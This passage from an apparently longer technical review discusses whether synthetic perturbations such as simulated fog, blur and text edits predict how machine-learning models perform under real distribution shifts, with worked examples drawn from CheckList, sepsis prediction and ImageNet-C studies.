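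Yu suggests that NICO++ is easy because its backgrounds change the inputs without much change in how labels relate to them. CelebA is hard because the models learned from photographs in which blond people were mostly women, and they confidently label the blond men in the test as not blond. A method that relies on confidence then forecasts too high, as with the phone system that recorded milliseconds. So the kind of mistake a shift causes may matter more than whether the shift is synthetic.

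ODP-Bench tests label-free estimators, not expert-written perturbations, and none of its ten methods learns from perturbed labelled copies as the method of Redyuk and colleagues does. Its results still matter to the sceptical case because they reveal a weakness in how such estimators were validated. Researchers had mostly demonstrated them on the CIFAR and ImageNet perturbations, and success there turned out to be a poor guide to success on wildlife-camera images. The tabular tests of Redyuk and colleagues deserve the same caution because they used only artificial errors.

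### Collecting labelled data from new sites

Taori and colleagues recommend that developers also evaluate robust models on natural shifts. For a particular deployment, this means collecting and labelling real cases at new sites. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) argues instead that synthetic perturbations make collecting such images unnecessary. It bases this on a correlation in driving scenes, which *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) also reports.

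The number of labels can be small. In the roadside-camera example, the simulated fog gave an estimated accuracy of 0.74, but the true value was 0.64. An estimate from 100 labelled frames of real fog would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.36/100}$, or about 0.05, and would typically be off by 4 points instead of 10. The frames would have to come from several foggy days, though, because frames from a single morning are nearly identical.

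The larger obstacles are access and time. Baek and colleagues did not need to label their images, because they photographed pictures that already had labels, but they still needed a dark room, a remotely controlled camera and three people to review the photographs. The programmed pauses between shots alone add up to roughly 60 hours. Shankar and colleagues, who made both video datasets, had human experts inspect every sequence to check that the object was visible and matched its label. In medicine, labelling may require a specialist.

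One new site may not be enough either. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points and averages 75%. With $N$ labelled scans spread evenly over $k$ hospitals, the standard error of the estimated average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{k} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{N}}.$$

A thousand scans from one hospital give 5.2 points, and a hundred scans from each of ten hospitals give 2.1. Labelling costs the same in both cases, but the second requires agreements with ten hospitals. Even then, the next hospital will typically differ from the average by several points, and only data from that hospital can show whether it falls above or below.

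## The view that perturbations test requirements and worst cases

A hospital with no labelled scans of its own may only need to know that a model tolerates the changes its staff expect, or how badly the model could do if those changes were as unfavourable as possible, rather than exactly how accurate it will be there. These results aren't forecasts, and they don't require experts to supply the weights $w_k$ in the estimator $\hat R$, which they often can't do.

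### Requirements and pass marks

In a requirement test, an expert names a change that the model must tolerate and sets a pass mark, and the model passes or fails. Software engineers have long tested programs in a similar way, by checking the output for a given input without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the practice to language models with a method and software tool called CheckList. The user goes through a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names, typos or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each:

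- A *minimum functionality test* uses short sentences with an obvious answer, such as "The food is not poor."
- An *invariance test* applies a label-preserving perturbation and expects the same prediction. Replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change whether the model reads the tweet as a complaint.
- A *directional test* expects the prediction to move a certain way. Adding "You are lame." shouldn't make a tweet more positive.

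The team tried CheckList on three commercial programs that rate text as positive, negative or neutral, and on two research models from 2018 and 2019. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
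| Negated criticism ("not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Criticism negated at the end ("but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

BERT correctly classified 91.5% of held-out film reviews that contained a negation, so it would have appeared to handle negation well in an ordinary test, but it failed 84.8% of the sentences in the last row. All five models are long out of date, but newer ones also differ in ways their headline scores don't show. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that medical models with similar leaderboard scores responded very differently to stress tests such as missing inputs, changed formats and substituted images.

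An invariance test needs no labels, because it compares two predictions of the same model. If the tester changes each input once and counts every changed prediction as a failure, accuracy can't change by more than the failure rate, since it can only change where a prediction does. But passing doesn't show how accurate the model was on the original inputs. A program that calls every tweet positive, for example, passes every invariance test. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warn that passing a few simple tests doesn't show that a model is fair.

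The list of abilities seems to matter more than the software. Eighteen people had two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both the list and the software found 6.2. In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for the commercial program found many bugs it hadn't known about, although it already had its own tests for negation.

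### Writing a specification for one task

CheckList's abilities apply to most language tasks. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, argue that medical models need a list for each task. They looked at over 50 biomedical models and found that 31.4% came with no test of robustness at all. Another 33.3% came with results on several datasets, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 3.9% had tests on synthetic data. (The percentages fit a total of 51 models, so this would be two.)

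Xian and colleagues define a *robustness specification* as the set of conditions that a model for a given task must handle. Each condition pairs something that could degrade the input with the performance measure to protect. Their example for a chatbot that sells over-the-counter medicine includes typos, conversations of up to 12 turns, harmful drug combinations and drugs that don't exist. A model that drafts reports on MRI scans must handle common image faults and scans from the four largest scanner manufacturers.

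They contrast this with security-style tests, which allow any change to a text within a certain number of edits, or any change to an image within a certain distance. Many of these changes would never happen in a clinic. Xian and colleagues would rather test typos and distracting medical details than random strings of characters.

Some of their conditions have no correct answer to preserve. The MRI model may refuse to write a report if the image quality is too poor, and the chatbot must refuse to supply prescription drugs. The estimator $\hat R$ handles such cases poorly because it assumes that the original label stays correct after the perturbation. A requirement can instead specify refusal as the correct response.

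The examples lack a pass mark. Xian and colleagues don't say how often the model may fail in the scenarios they list, and Ribeiro and colleagues report failure rates without saying which are acceptable. Showing that a model meets a strict mark also takes many test cases. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 cases with no failures, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass 299 in a row with probability $0.99^{299}$, or about 5%.

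Sometimes the exact pass mark hardly matters. In the question-answering tests by Cui and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost so much more accuracy than the other models that any limit set between its loss and theirs gives the same verdict. Setting a separate pass mark for every requirement matters more. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* averages five stress tests into one score between 0 and 1, which is convenient for ranking models, but a model that scores 0.8 on all five then gets the same result as one that scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth.

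### A failure of unknown frequency

Suppose a pharmacy runs the chatbot that Xian and colleagues describe. (The numbers are invented.) Its staff write 200 requests that misspell the name of a prescription drug, and the chatbot wrongly places an order in 12 of them, or 6%. The pharmacy handles 10,000 requests a day, which is 3.65 million a year. Nobody has counted how many of them misspell a prescription drug. If that share is $q$, the expected number of wrong orders per year is

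$$3{,}650{,}000 \times 0.06 \times q.$$

This is more than 1 whenever $q$ is above one in 219,000. The staff may not know whether the share is one in a thousand or one in fifty, but they can be fairly sure it's more than one in 219,000. At one in a thousand, the chatbot would place 219 wrong orders a year. If the pharmacy will not accept even one, it has to fix the chatbot before anyone estimates $q$.

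This decision depends only on whether the failure's frequency is above or below a threshold, so it doesn't require estimating the frequency as a forecast would. The threshold is lower, and the question easier to answer, when the failure is more harmful and easier to fix. The same reasoning would help little with the decision if typos only made the chatbot less polite.

Sometimes nobody can measure how often a perturbation occurs. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* tested 11 models used in biology and found that subtle biological changes, often too small for current instruments to detect, could severely alter the models' outputs. A laboratory can't count changes that its instruments miss, so it can't weight them by frequency in a forecast. It can still learn from the test that two samples it considers identical may get very different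 results.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

An expert may know which part of a deployment will differ without knowing how. For example, another hospital may have similar patients, but its doctors may order blood tests for different ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues use only the existing test data to estimate how badly a model could perform under such a change.

The expert names the variables whose distribution stays fixed, $Z$, and the variables that may change, $W$. Here $Z$ could be the patient's age and $W$ whether the doctor ordered the test. The expert also chooses a size, $1-\alpha$, such as 40% of the patients. The method then looks for the 40% on whom the model does worst, with the restriction that $Z$ must be distributed as in the full data:

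$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\; \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(W,Z)\mid Z\big] = 1-\alpha$$

$P$ is the source distribution, and $\mu(W,Z)$ is the average loss of patients with the same values of $W$ and $Z$. The function $h$, between 0 and 1, is the share of those patients that the method selects. The constraint makes the method select the same share of patients at every value of $Z$, so it can't select only old patients if the age distribution is supposed to stay fixed.

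These ten patients are invented. The loss is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.

| Patient | Age | Test ordered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 65 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | Under 65 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 3 | Under 65 | No | 0.2 |
| 4 | Under 65 | No | 0.1 |
| 5 | Under 65 | No | 0.0 |
| 6 | 65 or over | Yes | 0.9 |
| 7 | 65 or over | Yes | 0.5 |
| 8 | 65 or over | No | 0.8 |
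| 9 | 65 or over | No | 0.4 |
| 10 | 65 or over | No | 0.3 |

The average loss is 0.40. Among patients under 65, it is 0.4 for those with a test and 0.1 for those without. Among older patients, it is 0.7 with a test and 0.5 without.

With $1-\alpha = 0.4$, the method must take two of the five patients in each age group. The tested ones have the higher average in both, so it takes patients 1, 2, 6 and 7:

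$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{0.4} \times \frac{0.4 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.7}{10} = 0.55$$

This is the loss to expect at a hospital that orders the test for everybody and has the same mix of ages.

If age could change too, the method would select patients 6 and 7 and any two of the untested older patients, for a loss of 0.60. That would describe a hospital with no patients under 65, which isn't what the expert asked about. Selecting the four highest individual losses would give 0.675, but hospitals don't choose patients by whether a model is wrong about them. The method therefore uses the group averages $\mu$, which leaves out patient 8 despite a loss of 0.8.

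Real data have too many combinations of values for simple averages, so Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the test data into parts. For each part, they use the other parts to fit a model that predicts a patient's loss from $W$ and $Z$. They also use those other parts to estimate a threshold above which a patient's predicted loss falls in the worst share for patients with similar $Z$. They select the patients above the threshold, then use those patients' actual losses to correct the predicted ones. The procedure also gives a confidence interval, which widens as the subpopulation shrinks. For very small subpopulations, the fitted models may smooth over rare groups with high losses, so the procedure can underestimate the worst-case loss.

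### Sepsis at a second hospital

The team tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. In evaluating the model on 10,000 held-out patients, the team kept demographics and sepsis status fixed and let the ordering of laboratory tests change.

A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the tests for 23% of them, versus 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the ordering rate in the worst subpopulation reached 23% when the size was 0.39. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subpopulation and well inside the 95% interval.

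The worst case was close to a correct forecast here, but the method guarantees only a lower bound, and accuracy at the second hospital could have been well above it. The team also needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which size of shift to look at. High accuracy is also easy to reach on this task. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

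Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest using such results for warning labels. Their sepsis model does worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though even doubling the rate of test orders lowered its accuracy only a little.

A worst case can also be too pessimistic to act on. A model that is wrong about 10% of all patients could be wrong about as many as 25% of the worst 40%, and about all of the worst 10%. The estimate comes closer to those limits the better $W$ and $Z$ predict the model's mistakes, so it tends to get worse as the expert allows more variables to change. With enough variables, it describes a hospital whose doctors order tests in exactly the pattern that causes this model to make the most mistakes, which is too unlikely to be a reason to reject the model.

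The estimate could also be wrong in either direction because the method treats the loss for each combination of $W$ and $Z$ as fixed. Perhaps the tested older patients had a high loss because doctors tested the ones who looked most ill. A hospital that tests everybody would also test healthier people, and the loss for tested patients would no longer be 0.7. To avoid this, $Z$ has to include the doctors' reasons for ordering the test.

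The other assumption is that the source data contain the cases that matter. If no patient under 65 had been tested, the method would still have to take two of the five, both untested. The number it returned would leave out what happens when the new hospital tests young people.

### How large a change the model can take

One can also start from an unacceptable loss and find the change that would cause it. In the ten-patient example, each group's average stays the same and only the share $t$ of tested patients changes, equally in both age groups, so the average loss is $0.3 + 0.25t$. If the hospital's limit is 0.50, the loss reaches it when doctors order the test for 80% of patients, up from 40% now. An administrator may find it easier to say whether any hospital would test 80% of its patients than to predict the rate at a particular one.

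Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn this into a general measure. Their *stability criterion* is the smallest total cost of changing the data so that the model's average loss reaches a limit $r$. The change may alter inputs, reweight cases or do both. Moving a case from input $\hat x$ to $x$ and changing its weight from 1 to $w$ costs

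$$\theta_1\, w\, \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \theta_2\,(w \log w - w + 1).$$

The first term penalizes altering the input and the second penalizes reweighting. Labels can't change. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, as in the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, only the inputs can change. A higher total means a more stable model.

The balance between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can determine which model looks best. Blanchet and colleagues trained neural networks to predict whether Californians earn more than $50,000 a year. Adversarial training gave the more stable network when altering inputs was lightly penalized, while a method that gives more weight to high-loss cases in training did better when reweighting was lightly penalized. Both did better than ordinary training. Experts can therefore use their knowledge of the likely shift to choose the balance.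 An engineer who expects faulty sensors should choose a different balance from one who expects different customers.

The criterion can also allow only one feature to change. When the team applied this version to income prediction, they found that two models were unusually sensitive to the feature that marks a person as American Indian. They then compared racial groups and found that the neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% in the group where it did worst.

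But the criterion is harder to use as a guide to a deployment than the 80% in the ten-patient example. Its value mixes squared distances with changes in weight, so a hospital can't tell whether 0.3 is large. The search also looks for the change that does the most harm to the model for its size. When the loss simply counts mistakes, the search moves cases just far enough for the model to get them wrong, and there is no reason to expect a real change to do that. The criterion is better suited to comparing models and finding weak points.

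### Generating test data for a stated shift

Sometimes the expert can partly describe the new population. A company entering a new country may know the ages of its future customers but nothing else about them. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose generating test data for such cases with a method called 3S. They train a generative model on the labelled test data, draw new ages from the stated distribution, and have the generative model fill in everything else, including the label, to match each age.

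They compared it with two simpler ways to imitate an older population. *Mean-shifting* adds the same number of years to everyone's age and leaves the rest of the record, including the label, unchanged, so a student of 20 becomes a student of 60. It is a perturbation of the kind described in earlier sections. *Rejection sampling* discards records until the remaining people have the right ages. The remaining records are all real, but there may be very few of them.

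The team shifted one feature at a time and compared each method's estimate of accuracy with accuracy on a large set of unseen real data. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the average error was 2.6 points for 3S, 5.9 for mean-shifting and 15.9 for rejection sampling. Over all five datasets, rejection sampling was off by 20 points on average. Mean-shifting is a crude perturbation, but on the income data it did much better than rejection sampling, which uses only real cases, probably because so few of those cases remained.

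A second experiment used a natural shift. The team trained several models on American cancer records and estimated their accuracy on British ones. 3S and rejection sampling used only the British distributions of some features, while three other methods used all the British inputs without their labels.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3S | 0.023 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.180 |
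| Difference in average confidence | 0.201 |
| Reweighting the American cases | 0.215 |
| Confidence threshold (ATC) | 0.249 |
| Accuracy on the American data | 0.258 |

An error of about 2 points on a natural shift is small enough to count as a forecast, and 3S also ranked the models correctly. For one of the models, though, rejection sampling was more accurate, with an error of 0.028 compared with 0.051 for 3S. Van Breugel and colleagues suspect that the methods that rely on confidence don't suit the kinds of model common for tabular data, so those methods may have been at a disadvantage. The main results also cover only one pair of countries.

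3S assumes that the stated features relate to the rest of a record as they did before the shift. If British patients had better or worse prospects than American patients of the same age and cancer stage for reasons outside the data, the generated labels would be wrong, so the team excludes concept shift. It also warns that the generative model can do poorly with only a handful of real examples, or for large shifts that the data hardly cover. But it argues that the results can still show which scenarios are worse even when the absolute estimates are wrong. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, similarly value generated images for changing one factor at a time, such as lighting, so that an engineer can see which factor causes the failures.

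### When a decision needs an expected figure

Someone who wants forecasts can reply that a hospital or company must eventually choose between using a model and doing something else. Every model fails under some conditions, and so does whatever it would replace. The hospital or company needs to know roughly how often the model will help and how often it will do harm, so that it can weigh a benefit on most days against harm on a few.

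This isn't always true. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their sepsis model with qSOFA, a simple score that doctors already use to spot patients who are getting worse. Even on the subpopulations where the model did worst, it was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every subpopulation size. If that also held for missed cases of sepsis, a hospital with any of those ordering patterns could prefer the model without a forecast.

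Often neither option is better everywhere. In the roadside-camera example, the model's accuracy was 0.92 on normal frames, 0.74 in fog and 0.66 with blur. Suppose a rival model scores 0.82, 0.81 and 0.78, and that the tests with simulated fog and blur are accurate. The operators can't give exact weights, but they are sure that fog will affect between 20% and 50% of frames and blur between 5% and 15%. The last column uses their best guess of 30% fog and 10% blur:

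| Model | Worst case within the ranges | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Rival | 0.81 | 0.81 |

An operator who looks only at the worst case would buy the rival, and would give up about 3 points of accuracy if the best guess is right. A requirement of at least 0.70 in every condition would also favour the rival, since the original model falls short on blur. Choosing the rival may be right if missing a cyclist in a blurred frame is much worse than making several mistakes in clear weather. If all mistakes are equally bad, the choice depends on expected accuracy. With blur at 10%, the original model is more accurate as long as fog affects less than about 46% of frames, so the operator only needs to know whether fog is likely to be above or below that level.

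## Does a perturbation have to resemble the real change?

In the roadside-camera example, the forecast was 3 points too high because the simulated fog was easier than real fog. More realistic fog would fix that, but realism may not always be necessary. A perturbation can predict well by copying the real change so closely that the model receives nearly the same input. A perturbation that looks quite different can also predict well if it degrades performance in the same way, so that models that do well under the perturbation also do well under the real change.

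If a perturbation must closely copy the real change, an engineer has to measure the camera and study how fog scatters light. If it only has to harm models in the same way, she can use an existing set of perturbations, provided somebody has shown that they do. Most of the sceptics' evidence doesn't show which is required, because it covers natural shifts that nobody had tried to copy. Comparing simulated weather with real weather, or simulated blur with real blur, is a more direct test.

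### Simulated weather and real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues ran the weather comparison on street scenes. They tested segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. They scored the models by *mean intersection over union*, which is the area assigned to a class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the area assigned to it in either, averaged over all classes.

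The models had been trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes photographed in typical weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The team applied each of the 15 ImageNet-C perturbations to Cityscapes' validation images at the third of five severity levels, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. They then tested the same models on ACDC, which contains real street scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog.

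| Perturbation | Real condition | Correlation between scores | Chance of picking the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The last column converts each correlation $r$ into the probability that a buyer who chooses between two models by their scores on perturbed images gets the one that performs better in the real condition. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$. Choosing at random would give 50%.

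Simulated snow predicts best, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it doesn't look like real snow to people. Simulated fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog, and simulated frost, a half-transparent picture of frost laid over the scene, is a better one. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect the model in similar ways. These results suggest that a perturbation doesn't have to look like the real change to predict its effect.

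Some of the pattern could be due to chance. With the 26 model designs listed for Cityscapes, the 95% intervals are about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow, −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.40 to 0.85 for frost as a predictor of fog. Snow's lead over fog is therefore fairly safe, but frost's is less so. Many of the designs are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated designs would.

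The fog result may still come from a failure to copy something that matters. In uniform fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera directly falls with its distance $d$:

$$t(d) = e^{-\beta d}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$ per metre, 82% of the light from a car 20 metres away gets through, but only 14% from a car at 200 metres. The simulated fog does not vary with distance, so it can be too thick over the near car and too thin over the far one. A model that is unusually good at small, distant objects would benefit more from that skill in the simulation than in real fog, which hides many of those objects. Agnihotri and colleagues intend to test newer perturbations that account for distance.

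Brightness is mismatched in a different way. The standard code for this perturbation makes a picture lighter, whereas imitating night requires making it darker. Its low correlation is a reason to choose perturbations carefully, but it is weak evidence about how well a simulation of darkness would do.

### How much of the correlation is clean performance

The sceptics' main objection to raw correlations was that better models tend to do better on every test, which is why Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness instead. Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores with raw scores and describe no correction for clean performance. One can work out how much a correction might matter. If clean performance has a correlation of $c$ with the scores on both perturbed and real images, the correlation that remains after removing it is

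$$\frac{0.759 - c^2}{1 - c^2}.$$

This is 0.53 if $c$ is 0.7, and 0.33 if $c$ is 0.8. The true value of $c$ may be lower than either. On a different dataset, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports only "some correlation" between clean performance and performance under the worst perturbation, and it names a model family, DeepLabV3, that performs poorly under perturbations. Clean performance is also unlikely to fully explain the correlations in the weather table, because they range from 0.27 to 0.87 even though each model's clean score is the same in every row.

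Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to photograph such conditions in the field. This goes further than their results. A correlation of 0.759 leaves about 42% of the variance between models unexplained, and it doesn't measure forecast error. In one place they limit the conclusion to relative comparisons, and they warn that the perturbations aren't equally reliable for every condition. They also needed ACDC's real photographs to discover that the snow perturbation works and the fog perturbation doesn't, and an operator who faces dust storms or low sun has no such photographs to check against.

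### Simulated blur and blurry photographs

The evidence for blur is better in this respect. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched Flickr for the names of objects together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared the error rates of ten classifiers on these photographs with their error rates on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur, which imitate a lens out of focus, frosted glass, motion and zooming. The error rates are in per cent:

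| Model | Clean images | Simulated blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + pretraining on ten times more images | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| + self-attention layers | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| + training with speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| + training with pictures in artistic styles | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
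| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

(For ResNet-152, the published figures for the four separate blurs don't average to 58. They match that network's relative scores elsewhere in the paper, and converting those back to error rates does give about 58.)

The models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The adversarially trained network does so much worse than the others on everything that it would dominate a Pearson correlation, but without it the Pearson correlation is still 0.94. Correcting for clean performance does not weaken the relationship. The remaining nine models have clean error rates between 21.7% and 25.4%, which have almost no correlation with their errors on simulated blur, and removing the effect of clean error leaves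 a correlation of 0.97.

Simulated blur thus exposed differences between these models that clean accuracy missed, and those differences carried over to real photographs. This is the clearest case so far of a perturbation that predicts its real counterpart, but the evidence comes from only nine models, eight of them versions of the same network. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of each real error rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Comparisons between models are more precise than that because all the models were tested on the same photographs, but the order of the four models between 54.2% and 54.8% still means little.

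The improvements are smaller on real blur than on simulated blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on simulated blur by 20 points and the error on real blurry photographs by 7. Across the nine models, a reduction of 3 points on simulated blur corresponds to a reduction of about 1 point on real blur. An engineer who used the simulation to choose between training methods would have chosen well but would have expected too large an improvement on real photographs.

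Real blurry photographs may be hard for reasons other than blur, such as odd framing or an object half out of the picture, and resistance to blur doesn't help with those. The training methods may also teach a network to cope with computed distortions in particular. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that neither method uses ImageNet-C's own perturbations, but a training distortion can still be close to a test distortion.

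### Predicting blur from compression

Hendrycks and colleagues also published each model's errors on the other 11 ImageNet-C perturbations, which makes a direct test of resemblance possible. If looking like blur is what makes simulated blur predictive, then a change in brightness or a layer of fog should predict errors on blurry photographs much less well. These correlations follow from the published errors of the same nine models:

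| Errors on | Correlation with errors on real blurry photographs |
|---|---|
| The four blurs, averaged | 0.94 |
| All 15 perturbations, averaged | 0.91 |
| Single blurs | 0.83 to 0.93 |
| JPEG compression | 0.90 |
| Elastic distortion (local stretching) | 0.89 |
| Fog | 0.86 |
| Brightness | 0.79 |
| Three kinds of noise | 0.57 to 0.65 |

Error under compression predicted error on blurry photographs about as well as error under individual blurs did, and the average over all perturbations was almost as good as the average over the blurs. Nine models are too few to distinguish 0.83 from 0.93. Only the noise perturbations predicted clearly worse than the other groups.

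The likely reason is that compression, stretching and blur damage fine detail, while noise adds false detail. Many image classifiers rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, and a network that relies on it less should do better when texture is damaged. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a similar explanation for their results on ImageNet-R, whose paintings and toys have textures unlike those in photographs. None of the 15 perturbations looks like a painting or a toy, but across the nine models, average error on the perturbations correlates at 0.82 with error on ImageNet-R.

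A perturbation can therefore stand in for a change it doesn't resemble if both remove the same cue. The engineer then has to work out what the real change removes from the input, which may be easier than reproducing its appearance.

### Changes that leave the texture alone

Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings on blur and renditions "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Two other experiments in the same paper show the limits of that validation. In the first, they trained networks to recognize 20 kinds of business, such as a bakery or a car wash, from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system, but it rose to 56.7% on pictures from France.

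None of the training methods narrowed this gap. Every network's error rose by between 28.6 and 29.5 points in France, whether it was trained with AugMix, DeepAugment, speckle noise, artistic styles or none of them. DeepAugment had done better than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but its error in France was 3.7 points higher than AugMix's because it was already worse on North American images. Blur and noise don't imitate the differences between French and North American buildings and shop designs.

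The second experiment tested how well networks could name clothes in photographs when the clothes were partly covered. *Random erasure*, a training method that deletes rectangles from pictures to imitate this covering, raised the score on heavily covered clothes from 41.2 to 42.6 out of 100. Training on pictures in artistic styles raised it further, to 43.2, although that method covers nothing up.

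The same methods also raised the score on ordinary photographs, from 77.6 to 78.9 and 80.2, so the loss from covering the clothes was 36 or 37 points in all three cases. Neither method made the network better at handling covered clothes in particular, which makes this result weaker evidence against resemblance than it first appears. A deleted rectangle may be too simple an imitation of an arm or a bag, or a network may be unable to recover hidden details.

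### Grouping perturbations by the damage they do

If shared damage is what counts, one can measure it between perturbations without real photographs. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes a score for this, in which two perturbations *overlap* when networks robust to one tend to be robust to the other. In the nine models above, for example, blur and compression would overlap strongly, and blur and noise much less. A benchmark with ten overlapping perturbations is little better than one with two or three, and its average counts the same weakness many times.

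*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) used the score to sort 40 perturbations into six categories. The correlation between robustness to one perturbation and robustness to another averaged 0.67 if both belonged to the same category and 0.10 if they didn't. Among benchmarks built from different selections of perturbations, those covering more categories better predicted robustness to natural shifts.

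Some arithmetic shows why coverage helps. Suppose a real change harms models like an even mixture of all six categories, and a developer can afford six perturbations. The correlation between two averages is the mean correlation across them, divided by the square root of the product of the mean correlations inside each (counting each item's correlation of 1 with itself). With one perturbation from each category, this is

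$$\frac{(0.67 + 5 \times 0.10)/6}{(1 + 5 \times 0.10)/6} = 0.78.$$

With all six from a single category, the numerator stays the same, but the benchmark's own items are now much more alike:

$$\frac{(0.67 + 5 \times 0.10)/6}{\sqrt{(1 + 5 \times 0.67)/6 \times (1 + 5 \times 0.10)/6}} = 0.46.$$

The answer reverses if the real change behaves like a single perturbation from one known category:

| Six perturbations chosen from | Change that mixes all categories | Change in one known category |
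|---|---|---|
| One category (the known one, if there is one) | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| All six categories | 0.78 | 0.39 |

An expert who is right about the type of change can thus do about twice as well with several versions of that type as with a general benchmark. If she doesn't know what will change, she should use perturbations from different categories, because six from a single wrong category would have a correlation of only about 0.12 with the real change.

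The nine models in the blur comparison don't fit this table, because the average of all 15 perturbations was nearly as good as the average of the blurs. Several of the techniques that Hendrycks and colleagues tested help against many perturbations at once, which pushes the correlations between categories far above 0.10. Knowing the type of change therefore helps a lot when the candidate models are robust to different things, but little when some are generally more robust than others.

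Older benchmarks still did better on one natural shift, ImageNetV2. The new collections reached a correlation of 0.785, while ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (which tests whether predictions stay steady while a picture changes slightly) had correlations ranging from 0.857 to 0.920. ImageNetV2 contains no obvious blur or bad weather for a well-chosen category to match. Broad coverage wasn't the best choice here, though it is a sensible default when the change is unknown.

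### Training against the stand-in

An exact copy of the real change works for any model, including future ones, because a model produces the same output for identical pictures. If a perturbation merely does similar damage, that similarity is a pattern among the models tested, and a developer can build a model that breaks it. Taori and colleagues likewise don't regard their own correlations between synthetic and natural shifts as causal.

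Training with speckle noise shows how the regularity can fail. It reduced ResNet-50's error on one closely related kind of noise from 82 to 47 on ImageNet-C's scale, where the 2012 network AlexNet scores 100. But its error on real blurry photographs fell only from 58.7% to 56.9%. Anyone who had used noise as a stand-in for poor picture quality in general would have greatly overestimated the improvement on these photographs.

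In Baek and colleagues' test with a real camera, fine-tuning with DeepAugment and AugMix also helped on ImageNet-C but not on the photographs. The models in the weather comparison were trained on Cityscapes, so the correlation of 0.867 for snow may not hold for a model whose developers added artificial snow to its training pictures. A buyer who relies on a perturbation test should ask the supplier what the model was trained on, and a developer should keep some perturbations out of training.

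A stand-in also can't predict a model's error rate on its own. For the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the error is 45% on simulated blur and 51.7% on real blurry photographs. A line fitted to the other eight models (again without the adversarially trained one) predicts 50.0%, which reduces the mistake from 6.7 points to 1.7. But fitting the line requires those eight models' results on labelled blurry photographs, and anyone who has the photographs can test the ninth model on them directly. The correction is useful mainly when someone else holds the real data and publishes only the scores.

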